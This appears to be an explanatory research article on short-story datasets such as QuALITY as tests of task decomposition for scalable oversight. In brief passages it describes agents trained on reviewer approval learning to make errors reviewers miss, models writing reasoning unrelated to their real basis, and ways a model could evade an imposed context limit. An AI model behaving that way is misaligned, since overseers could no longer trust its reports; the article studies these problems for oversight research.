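# Short stories as tests of task decomposition when one model can read the whole text

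## Why short stories were used to test decomposition

Decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller subtasks. Each subtask goes to a worker, which may be a person or a single call to an AI model, and each worker sees only part of the material. AI safety researchers study decomposition because it might let people supervise AI systems on work that no one could check as a whole. Several experiments have used short texts, especially science fiction stories of a few thousand words. When researchers first chose those stories, most language models could not read a whole one at once, but current models can read more than a hundred.

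### The supervision problem and factored cognition

Developers train language models partly by having people rate their outputs and training the models to produce outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on which they cannot, because the tasks lack clear criteria for success and human judgement about them is systematically wrong. The paper's main example is safety research. An AI agent might run many experiments and conclude that the next model is safe to deploy, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether the experiments support that conclusion. An agent trained on reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

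"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that try to give better feedback on tasks like these. One option Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to break the task into subtasks that people can supervise more easily. They doubt that existing versions are good enough, because someone still has to combine the partial answers, and answers that share assumptions can all be wrong at once.

The version of the proposal most relevant to the story experiments is factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought developed from about 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she cannot learn an unfamiliar branch of physics in that time. Suppose she may also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who have the same skills and the same 15 minutes but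 run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. With their help she can do much more. If each copy may also call on 100 copies, she has 10,100 helpers, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes. Factored cognition covers any arrangement like this, in which many small and mostly independent tasks add up to sophisticated reasoning.

Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a training scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano, connects task decomposition to AI. People do small tasks and record how they did them. A model learns to imitate the records, and many calls to that model then replace the fast assistants. People would only have to demonstrate or check small pieces of work. The scheme depends on whether hard questions can be split into pieces that a worker can handle without knowing the rest, which an experiment can investigate.

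### Ought's film-review experiment

Ought first tested decomposition with people. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, asked whether a group could judge a claim about a film review when the judges had not read the review. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, notes that the work involved no machine learning. Its purpose was to learn whether Christiano's scheme and related schemes were viable.

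An expert read a whole review by the American critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built a tree-shaped argument for the claim, with the claim at the root, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each participant saw only one step. Some got the root claim with its subclaims and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others got a single subclaim with its quotations. At least four people rated each step, and a tree passed only if all its steps passed.

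The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 ratings. Participants who saw only a bare claim did no better than chance, which confirmed that they could not guess the answers from general knowledge. With the full trees and the most favourable scoring rule, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Under that rule, a step passed if its lowest rating, or one close to it, was above 23%.

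However, Ought picked this rule after seeing the data. A rule that required the 25th percentile of the ratings to be above 50% was 59% accurate. Trees with quotations but no subclaims reached 65% under their own best rule, and the data do not show whether adding subclaims helped. Ought called the method brittle, and Wei Dai, in a comment under Evans's post, said the results did not seem very conclusive. That seems fair, given 49 trees and a scoring rule chosen afterwards.

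The individual failures are more informative than the totals. In two of them, the evidence was spread across the text. One false claim held that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which anyone who read the whole review could work out from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate. No short quotation made this clear, so the participants had no way to see it. In another review, the critic spent a paragraph describing scenes in a way that amounted to praise, although hardly any single sentence in it praised the film. Ought expected larger trees to help, and hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

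An Ebert review might run to 5,000 characters, which any participant could have read in a few minutes. Ought kept the review from them so that they would stand in for workers on a task too big to read. The language models of the time didn't need this rule because they could only read a limited amount of text at once.

### Tokens and context windows

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says a token is roughly three quarters of an English word on average. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in during one call. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory and says the model's reply has to fit in it too.

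If a text and a question fit together in a model's context window, the simplest method is whole-text reading, in which one model gets both in a single call. If the text does not fit, an experimenter can cut it short, pick out passages that look relevant, or divide the reading among several calls and combine the results. OpenAI researchers divided the reading of entire books by training GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) presents this as a specific form of Christiano's amplification, in which the researchers fixed the division of labour in advance.

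Summaries are hard to score because two good summaries of a novel may share few sentences, and automatic similarity measures do not reliably track quality. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if someone has verified the correct answers.

### The making of QuALITY

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset from New York University, supplied such questions. It has 6,737 questions, each with four answer options, on 381 English texts. Of these, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are nonfiction, largely articles from the magazine *Slate*, so calling the texts "short stories" is a slight simplification.

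The texts run from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, or about 1,500 to 6,000 words, with a mean of 5,159 tokens. Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, not the units of a particular language model, but the ratio of words to tokens is close to the usual three-quarters. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts came from longer works that the team cut off at a reasonable place near 6,000 words, so some of the stories have no ending.

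An older dataset, NarrativeQA, used whole books and film scripts, but its question writers worked from summaries. Pang and colleagues wanted questions from people who had read everything. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers were assigned to each text, and each read all of it and wrote ten questions. Writers earned a bonus for every question that careful readers answered as intended and hurried readers got wrong.

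Two kinds of checkers then tried the questions:

- **Checkers with unlimited time** read the whole text and answered all 20 questions on it, which took them about 50 to 60 minutes. Three or five people did this for each text. Their answers and the writer's own, by majority, made up the answer key. The team dropped questions without a majority answer, and those that most checkers found ambiguous or unanswerable.
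- **Checkers with 45 seconds** saw the question and its options first. The text then appeared for 40 seconds, enough to skim or to search for a word, and after it vanished they had 5 more seconds to choose. Five people tried each question this way. They got 48.2% right, where blind guessing would give 25%.

The HARD half of the dataset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried checkers got wrong. To estimate human accuracy, the team had three new readers answer each of 367 questions on 20 texts. The majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the 367 questions and on 89.1% of the HARD ones among them. These percentages measure how often a majority of three readers agreed with a key that other readers had produced in much the same way.

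HARD questions are difficult to answer in a hurry, but their answers aren't necessarily spread over the whole story. The team asked the unhurried checkers how much of the text each question required. They chose "at least a third" or more 26.1% of the time for HARD questions, against 21.7% for the other half. In most cases they thought a few paragraphs would be enough. The checkers agreed poorly with one another, so these percentages are rough. Still, one worker who happened to get the right page could probably answer many HARD questions, and those questions test whether a method can find a passage more than whether it can combine scattered evidence. Ought's activists would have been a better test of combining evidence.

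### What the stories offered in 2021

To test decomposition, a researcher needs a task that the worker can't do alone but whose correct answer the researcher knows. It is hard to meet both requirements, because the tasks that raise concerns about oversight are the ones without known answers. A story of 5,000 tokens met both. GPT-3's context window could hold about two fifths of it, and Pang and colleagues wrote that most of the best models of the day could handle only a few hundred words at a time. Some models accepted more, including a version of Longformer that took up to 16,384 tokens, but it did worse than short-window models given 300 words of extracted sentences. The best system of any kind reached 55.4%.

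A person could read a whole story in less than an hour, so people could write questions and check one another's answers at a cost of $9.10 per question. A dataset on novels, with equally careful readers, would have cost many times as much. The answer key also made scoring simple. A researcher could split a story among five workers, combine their reports into an answer, and check it against the key without having to judge the reasoning in between.

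The limited worker was a model, and the well-informed overseer was a person who had an hour to read the story. The gap between what they knew came largely from the length of the text, so this arrangement lasted only while models' context windows were short.

### How context windows outgrew the stories

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, traces the growth of context windows. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens. The size doubled with each generation up to GPT-4, then jumped to around 100,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo, about the length of the first Harry Potter book. In autumn 2025 Anthropic still offered 200,000 tokens as standard, with a million on trial for some customers. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a million for all four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, with a maximum input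 of 922,000.

| Model | Year | Context window in tokens | QuALITY texts of mean length that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | about 100,000 | about 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | about 180 (input limit) |

The last column is approximate, because models differ in how they divide text into tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words for Anthropic's newer models and 750,000 for its older ones. At the lower figure, the longest text in QuALITY is about 11,000 tokens, or 1% of a million-token window. GPT-4 could already hold almost any of the stories in 2023.

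Researchers still use short stories to test decomposition. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) included 300 HARD questions in a study of how people and a model can share oversight work. They split the questions on which the model was least confident into subtasks, and they call decomposition a core strategy for scalable oversight. In 2021, researchers often had to divide a story to have a model answer questions about all of it. Dividing the story is now a choice, since a model can read the whole text in one call, which raises the question of what a divided reading tests.

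## Measuring what decomposition can still add to a short story

To find out what dividing a story adds, a researcher has to compare reading it in parts with reading it whole. Models now answer so many questions correctly after reading a whole story that a better method has little room to improve on them. Published scores on QuALITY give a rough idea of how much room is left. They also show how easily a difference between two models can be mistaken for a difference between two methods.

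### Three runs with one model

The procedure takes three runs on the same questions. In the first, the question-only baseline, the model gets each question and its answer options but no story. In the second, the same model reads the whole text. In the third, it does every step of the decomposed method: writing the subquestions, reading the pieces and combining the reports. If a stronger model does any of these steps, the scores no longer show what the method contributed.

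Three measures follow from the results:

- Gain = decomposed accuracy − whole-text accuracy
- Headroom = highest accuracy the answer key allows − whole-text accuracy
- Recovery rate = (decomposed accuracy − question-only accuracy) ÷ (whole-text accuracy − question-only accuracy)

Gain is positive only if decomposition outperforms reading the whole story, and it can't exceed the headroom. A recovery rate of 100% means the method matches whole-text reading, and 0% means it does no better than the model would without reading the story.

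*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to store documents in a model's weights, includes enough QuALITY scores to work out an example. Qwen3-8B, one of several small open models run for comparison, scored 26.1% without the text, 72.9% with all of it, and 64.5% with passages chosen by a retrieval system. Retrieval is simpler than decomposition, because a single call reads the chosen passages and answers, but the same arithmetic applies. The gain is 64.5 − 72.9, or −8.4 points, and the recovery rate is (64.5 − 26.1) ÷ (72.9 − 26.1), or 82%. The recovery rate for Llama-3.1-8B is 83%.

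The recovery rate is meaningless when the story barely improves a model's accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.8% without the text, 26.0% with the whole text and 26.1% with retrieved passages, all close to guessing, yet the formula gives a recovery rate of 142%. Anyone who reports a recovery rate should therefore also report the three accuracies.

The question-only baseline can also be well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best question-only model that Pang and colleagues tried in 2021 scored 43.3%. They had trained it on QuALITY's own training questions and a large set of school reading tests, and it had presumably learned patterns in how people write right and wrong options. The same model scored 55.4% with excerpts from the text, so the excerpts added only 12 points. The baseline can also rise if the model has memorised the stories, and wrong answer keys distort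 all three runs.

The ceiling is the hardest number in the headroom formula to estimate. The usual estimate is the human accuracy of 93.5%, but that figure comes from only 367 questions, so sampling error alone is about 2.5 points in either direction. A very careful reader might also do better than three paid checkers, so the real ceiling could be higher. A researcher who needs a better figure can take the questions that the model gets wrong when it reads the whole text, reread the stories, and decide whether the model's answer or the answer key is wrong. For a model that scores 91% on the 2,086 questions in QuALITY's development set, this means checking about 190 questions.

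### QuALITY scores since 2021

Pang and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for the four-option questions. Its first entry, from December 2021, is their own best system, which scored 55.4%. In June 2023, a Stanford entry reached 82.6% by combining GPT-4 with a method called RAPTOR. RAPTOR sorts the passages of a text into related groups and has a language model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries until they form a tree covering the whole text. To answer a question, it retrieves material from several levels of the tree.

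In January 2024, a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window, enough for any of the stories, scored 74.7%. The top entry, from September 2024, uses RAPTOR with GPT-4o and scored 83.1%. The leaderboard has not changed since then.

RAPTOR's apparent lead of about eight points over whole-text reading in these figures could easily be due to the stronger models used in its entries. The leaderboard has no entry for GPT-4 reading the stories whole, but *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that way on 202 questions about 15 QuALITY texts. GPT-4 scored 82.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 61.4%, so changing the model made a difference of about 21 points with the same method.

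Developers' own reports show that the leaderboard had stopped tracking the best results even before its last update. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5% in March 2024 with one worked example in its prompt, and 89.2% without one. The older Claude 2.1 scored 85.5% and 82.8% under the same conditions, which was already level with the leaderboard's top entry. The highest whole-text score in the table below is GPT-4o's 91.2%, which Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) measured on the development set in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*.

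| Date | Model | What it read | Accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | 300 words of extracted sentences | 55.4% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR | Retrieved passages and summaries | 82.6% |
| January 2024 | GPT-3.5 (16,000-token window) | Whole text | 74.7% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Whole text | 90.5% |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | Retrieved passages and summaries | 83.1% |
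| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Whole text | 91.2% |
| March 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Whole text | 72.9% |

The questions or prompts differ between some rows, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The last two dates refer to the papers, and GPT-4o itself is a 2024 model.

A brief search in October 2026 found no QuALITY score for a frontier model released in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 scores from Back and colleagues are for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Current frontier models probably do at least as well as GPT-4o, but giving a figure for them would require running the test.

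Scores on two-option versions of the questions can't fill this gap, because guessing is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A judge given the full text scored 92.5% with two options, while GPT-4o scored 91.2% with four. Someone who knew the answers to 85% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 92.5% with two options, but about 89% with four.

GPT-4o had 2.3 points of room to improve if the ceiling is 93.5%, or 8.8 points if the answer key contains no errors. The true figure is probably in between, and it would be smaller for a better model.

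### Divided and whole readings by the same model

Laitenberger and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the leaderboard. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer all 2,086 development questions by several methods, including RAPTOR, which Manning also co-authored.

Another was ReadAgent, which is closer to decomposition as Ought understood it. The model divides the story into pages at natural breaks and writes a short gist of each page. Then it reads the question and all the gists, chooses one to six pages to reread, and answers. The simplest method in the study cut the story into passages of up to 100 tokens, retrieved the ones most similar to the question, and gave them to the model in story order.

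| Method | GPT-4o | Gain | GPT-4o-mini | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 91.2% | | 81.0% | |
| ReadAgent | 87.4% | −3.8 | 79.7% | −1.3 |
| RAPTOR, up to 8,000 tokens | 84.9% | −6.3 | 76.3% | −4.7 |
| Simple retrieval, up to 8,000 tokens | 90.4% | −0.8 | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| Simple retrieval, up to 1,000 tokens | 81.7% | −9.5 | 73.1% | −7.9 |

RAPTOR appeared to lead by eight points but now trails by five or six. The GPT-4o-mini column is the fairer test of RAPTOR, because Laitenberger and colleagues saved money by having GPT-4o-mini write the summaries in both cases. Whole-text reading still leads by 4.7 points in that column. The texts averaged 5,800 tokens, and the only gain in the table, 0.2 points, came from a method that had room for nearly the whole story.

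The study has no question-only run, so it doesn't give exact recovery rates. This hardly matters for ReadAgent, whose recovery rate is between 91% and 94% if GPT-4o would score 25% to 50% without the text. The missing baseline matters more for weaker methods. Simple retrieval with 500 tokens scored 74.1%, and its recovery rate could be from 58% to 74% under the same assumption.

Retrieval also makes a useful fourth run. ReadAgent had GPT-4o read an average of 4,200 tokens per question, not counting the work of preparing the gists. Simple retrieval with a budget of 4,000 tokens scored 88.9%, 1.5 points more than ReadAgent. The gists and the choice of pages therefore did no better than a similarity search. A comparison with whole-text reading alone could have hidden this, because ReadAgent's recovery rate of over 90% might have looked like a success for divided reading.

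A variant of simple retrieval left the passages in order of relevance instead of story order. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o was reading most of a typical story in scrambled order, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 85.9%. Decomposed methods could also lose the order of events, since the reports that a call combines from separate workers may not show which events came first. It would be easy to label each report with its position in the story.

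Models don't always do best when they read the whole text. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long visual documents, tests nine models with either every page or only three retrieved pages. Five of them did worse with every page, by 3.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 13.3 points for Muse Glimmer 30B. Only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 clearly benefited, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. These documents can run to more than 100 pages and contain charts, so they are harder to read than a story of 5,000 tokens. Still, an older or smaller model may do better on a story when it is given only the relevant parts. That gain would be real for that model, but it might disappear with the next one.

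*VELD-QA* also tests the model with exactly the pages that contain the evidence, which QuALITY does not do. Even the best results with all pages were 2.3 to 4.8 points lower. The difference is an estimate of how much perfect selection could add. To make the same estimate for short stories, someone would have to mark the relevant passages for each question.

### How much of the story a question needs

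A high recovery rate is only interesting if the questions required combining evidence. If one paragraph is enough to answer a question, the worker who receives that paragraph can answer it without the other workers.

Pang and colleagues argued that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. In their experiment, they used the correct answer to search for relevant sentences, which no real system could do. With these excerpts, the best model scored only 78.3% on the development set, about 15 points below human accuracy.

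That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models were small, dated from 2021, and may have failed on excerpts that contained everything they needed. The experiment also has a flaw that could have raised the score. Sentences chosen for their similarity to the correct answer tend to resemble the correct option more than the wrong ones, so a model could sometimes pick the right option by matching words. Without this help, word matching does little on QuALITY. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the full text is right only 26.6% of the time. The 78.3% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what excerpts can support.

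The retrieval scores from Laitenberger and colleagues are better evidence, because GPT-4o is a much stronger reader and the search did not use the correct answer. With 500 tokens, about a twelfth of an average text, GPT-4o scored 74.1%. It scored 81.7% with 1,000 tokens and 86.4% with 2,000, about a third of the text. Reading the rest added less than five points. GPT-3.5 also gained little from reading the whole text on the 202 questions that An and colleagues used. It scored 58.9% or 59.4% with four retrieved chunks, depending on the search method, and 61.4% with the whole text, a difference of four or five questions.

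So perhaps one in twenty questions seems to depend on reading more than a third of the story. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the correct answers a model gives with 2,000 tokens are lucky guesses. The evidence for the other questions may still be scattered, since 2,000 tokens hold about twenty separate passages from anywhere in the story. A single call includes all of these passages, while a decomposed method might split them among several workers, none of which has the others' material.

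A question can also require the whole text and still be easy to divide. An and colleagues added to their QuALITY sample a few questions that no excerpt can answer, such as how many words the story contains. Decomposition handles the word count easily because each worker can count the words in one part and someone can add up the counts. The useful questions for testing decomposition are those in which the meaning of one passage depends on another, as with "kids" in Ought's film review.

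A researcher could find such questions by keeping those that a model answers correctly with the whole text but incorrectly with a small retrieval budget. For GPT-4o and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the 9.5-point difference means that at least 198 questions in the development set qualify. Some would qualify by luck, because a model that gives two options similar probabilities can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. It would be safer to select the questions with one model and test the decomposed method with another, or at least to run the selection several times.

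### How many questions a small gain requires

Suppose that whole-text reading scores 92% on a set of questions. A decomposed method then corrects the answers to 4% of the questions and spoils 2%, so it scores 94%. This would be impressive because the method would have fixed half of the model's errors. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, the method would have fixed roughly all the errors it could.

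Since both methods answer the same questions, the right analysis is a paired test, which uses only the questions on which one method is right and the other wrong. Let *p* be the share of such questions, here 6%, and *d* the difference in accuracy, here 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is

*n* = (1.96 × √*p* + 0.84 × √(*p* − *d*²))² ÷ *d*²

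which comes to about 1,175. In a sample of that size, the decomposed method would correct about 47 answers and spoil about 24, and the whole result would rest on those 71 questions. Testing each method on a separate set of questions would take about 2,550 questions per method.

QuALITY's development set has 1,065 HARD questions, which is slightly too few and would give the experiment a 76% chance of detecting the gain. With 300 HARD questions, the number in the study by Xu and colleagues, the chance would be about 29%. All 2,086 development questions would be enough by this calculation, but the easier half probably leaves less room for improvement. Detecting a smaller gain, such as from a method that corrected 3% of answers and spoiled 2%, would take about 3,900 questions, more than all the HARD questions in QuALITY. QuALITY's test set wouldn't help much because its answers are not public.

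These figures are valid only if QuALITY's questions are independent, and they are not. The 1,065 HARD questions cover 115 stories, roughly nine per story. If the boundary between two workers' sections cuts through an important scene, several answers about that story may be wrong together.

The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of questions per story and *r* is the correlation between the results of questions on the same story. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the requirement from 1,175 to about 1,660 questions, and 0.1 would raise it to about 2,150. Nobody knows the correlation before running the experiment, so planning for more stories with fewer questions on each is sensible. In the analysis, the researcher can resample whole stories instead of single questions so that the margin of error accounts for the correlation.

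Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 2,086 questions. Laitenberger and colleagues ran each method five times, and the scores typically varied by 0.2 or 0.3 points, but that variation only shows how stable a method is on these particular questions. For GPT-4o's score of 91.2%, the uncertainty from the number of questions is about 1.2 points in either direction, even before correcting for questions about the same story. ReadAgent's loss of 3.8 points is too large to blame on chance, but simple retrieval's loss of 0.8 points could easily be due to the choice of questions.

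### Keeping accuracy while making the steps checkable

Short stories are therefore a poor place to show that decomposition makes a strong model more accurate. But supervisors might want decomposition even if it adds no accuracy. When a model reads 6,000 words and picks an option, a supervisor who has not read the story learns very little about whether to trust the answer. If the answer comes from six small findings, each tied to a passage, the supervisor can check each one.

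However, the steps must be the real basis of the answer. Models can write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached their conclusion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether decomposition makes this less likely. It used an early model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

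They compared three ways of answering. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one call. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another, still in one call. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that leaves out the original question. It can use those answers to revise the remaining subquestions, and then answers the original question with the list of subquestions and answers in its prompt.

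Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 short multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. They tested whether an answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the answer changed. They also added biasing features to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

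| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate calls were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought but did best on all three measures of faithfulness. In the last row, writing subquestions within one call made the model more vulnerable to a biased prompt, which suggests why the separation matters. Answering the subquestions in separate calls mostly avoided the bias, because a call that gets only a subquestion can't see which answer the user suggested.

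The results don't show that a person could check the steps, because the study had no human checkers. A faithful step can still be false or too vague to verify. The final call also includes the original question, so a model that already has an answer can give it without using the subanswers. This seems quite likely with a strong model and a well-known subject.

A story experiment could next test whether the method loses less accuracy than a limit set in advance, say two points. If the two methods are equally accurate and disagree on 6% of the questions, this takes about 1,180 questions before any correction for questions that share a story, so the full development set might be large enough. ReadAgent with GPT-4o lost 3.8 points, so it would fail. With GPT-4o-mini it lost 1.3 points, which is under the limit but close enough that the margin of error would matter. However, ReadAgent was designed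 to extend what a model could read, and a method designed around checkable steps might lose more or less.

The same experiment would have to measure how well reviewers catch errors. The researcher could put deliberate errors in some of the workers' answers, give a reviewer one subquestion, the passage the worker read and the worker's answer, and count how many errors the reviewer catches. Short stories are still convenient for this because a person who has read the story can determine whether each step is right and check them all in an afternoon. With QuALITY's answer key, the researcher could also count how often every step passes review but the final answer is wrong, which Ought's failures suggest is the most important measure.

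## Imposing a context limit on the model that answers

A model with a million-token window doesn't need to divide a 5,000-token story. To test whether it can, a researcher has to limit each call to a small part of the text. The researcher then decides how much each worker reads, how much it may report, and what happens when a model exceeds the limit. These choices can change the result as much as the choice of model.

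Models also have context limits of their own. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle long sessions, distinguishes the context window, which no call can exceed, from the effective context window, the length beyond which a model's reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. The effective window is often much smaller, so dividing a text can help even if the whole text fits in the context window. A story of 5,000 tokens is probably well within both limits for a current frontier model.

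### How GPT-3 summarised books in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes the same decisions made under a real limit. Everything GPT-3 read and wrote in a call had to fit in a window of 2,048 tokens. The software cut each book into pieces of about 600 tokens, around 200 pieces for an average book, and the model summarised each piece in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, using at most 192 tokens per group, and repeated this until one summary was left. This usually took three rounds of combining, and the whole process took about 220 calls.

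Thirteen summaries of 128 tokens and a new one of 192 come to 1,856 tokens, which nearly fills the window. A worker on the lowest level used only about 730 tokens for its piece and its summary. The team filled the rest with summaries of earlier pieces, which gave a worker in the middle of a book some information about earlier events. Including the earlier text itself worked less well because too little of it fitted.

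Dividing the work also saved people's time. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. This reason for dividing the work would have remained even if the model had a longer context window.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate steps, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. It is clear from the chapter that this is for a dance, but the worker was given only its own piece and reported a proposal of marriage. The team also expected trouble with small hints of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary even if together they form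 a major theme.

GPT-3 could not read a whole book in one call, so the team could not measure how much dividing the book worsened the results. If the limit is imposed, a researcher can lift it, run the same model on the whole text, and calculate a recovery rate.

### The limit ratio

The limit ratio describes how tight a limit is:

Limit ratio = length of the text ÷ number of its tokens that one worker may read

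A QuALITY story of mean length has 5,159 tokens. If each worker may read at most 1,000 tokens, the ratio of story length to limit is 5.2, and covering the story takes six workers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.6, so one worker can read the whole story and the experiment doesn't test division.

Long reports can also weaken the test. Six reports of 300 tokens add up to 1,800 tokens, or 35% of the story's length. If the workers are given the question, they can fill their reports with the most relevant sentences, and combining the reports becomes close to ordinary retrieval. GPT-4o scored 86.4% on QuALITY with 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages, so a good score with reports this long would be little evidence that a model can combine partial findings.

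The simplest remedy is to give the coordinating call the same limit as the workers. The table shows the effect of this limit for a 5,159-token story if the coordinating call reads all the reports at once. The figures exclude the space needed for the question and answer, so real reports would have to be a little shorter.

| Tokens per call | Limit ratio | Workers | Longest report, in tokens | All reports as a share of the story |
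|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.3 | 11 | 45 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 6 | 166 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 3 | 666 | 39% |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 2 | 2,000 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 0.6 | 1 | none needed | |

At 4,000 tokens, the coordinating call can still receive most of the story, so the limit hardly restricts it. At 500 tokens, a worker has about 34 words to report everything that might matter, and it would make sense to combine the reports in stages, as GPT-3 did. The useful limits for a short story are probably between these two. Any single limit is arbitrary, so an experiment should test several and report the accuracy at each.

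Short stories can't match long texts in the ratio of total length to what each worker reads. Each GPT-3 worker read about 600 tokens of a book of some 120,000, a ratio of 200. To reach that ratio with an average QuALITY story, each worker would have to read 26 tokens, or about one sentence. Even a ratio of 40 leaves only 129 tokens per worker, a short paragraph.

### What the coordinating call sees and how many calls it makes

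In most current systems, a model that delegates a task gets back only the result. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, describes this as a trade in which the total number of tokens rises but the maximum in any one call falls. In a story experiment, the coordinating call must not see what the workers read, because that would give it the text of the story.

The researcher also has to decide whether the workers see the question. The book summaries in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* were general, and the team could clearly answer only 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts from the final summaries. When they added the question to every step, so that each worker looked for relevant information, the number rose to 29. The sample was small and the researchers judged it themselves, but the difference is large. This method requires a complete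 new set of calls for every question.

Giving the workers the question also has a disadvantage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that calls that were not given the original question were less affected by a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. As a compromise, the coordinating call could write a specific subquestion for each worker and leave out the four answer options.

A limit on the number of calls prevents the coordinating call from sending workers through the story repeatedly until they find something. One pass over the story in 1,000-token pieces takes six workers and one combining call. If the software can only halve the text, the pieces are still too long after two rounds, at 1,290 tokens, so it has to halve them again, for a total of eight pieces and 15 calls. Allowing a second pass seems reasonable, since people reread too, but the results should include the total number of tokens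 read across all calls.

### Stating a limit and enforcing it

A researcher can state the limit in the prompt, enforce it in software, or do both. If the limit is only stated, the model may still read the whole story. Its score is then a whole-text score, and the experiment may appear to show that dividing the task doesn't lower scores. If the software enforces a limit that the prompt doesn't mention, the model can't plan for it.

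The limit has to apply to everything that enters a call. If it covers only direct reading, the coordinating call can ask each worker to copy out its section and then read the story in their reports. Tools that run code can also get around the limit, because a program can search the whole text for a name and return three sentences, which leaves the model with very little to read but doesn't require any worker to do a subtask.

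If exceeding the limit only returns an error message, the model can try again with less text, but if it ends the run with a score of zero, a single early mistake counts the same as a wrong answer. Either way, the results should include the share of runs that reached the limit.

### Sandlund's 8,000-token limit

Sandlund both stated and enforced the limit. The model gets a question and the length of a document, but not the document itself, and has two tools. One reads the tokens between any two positions. The other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask that the calling model writes, and returns only the copy's final answer. Copies have the same tools, so they can start copies of their own.

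Each copy has 8,000 tokens for its instructions, the question, its reasoning, the text it reads and the answers it gets back, so fewer than 8,000 are left for the document. The prompt includes the 8,000-token limit and a warning that going over it ends the run. If a copy goes over, the model that started it gets a message that the copy overflowed.

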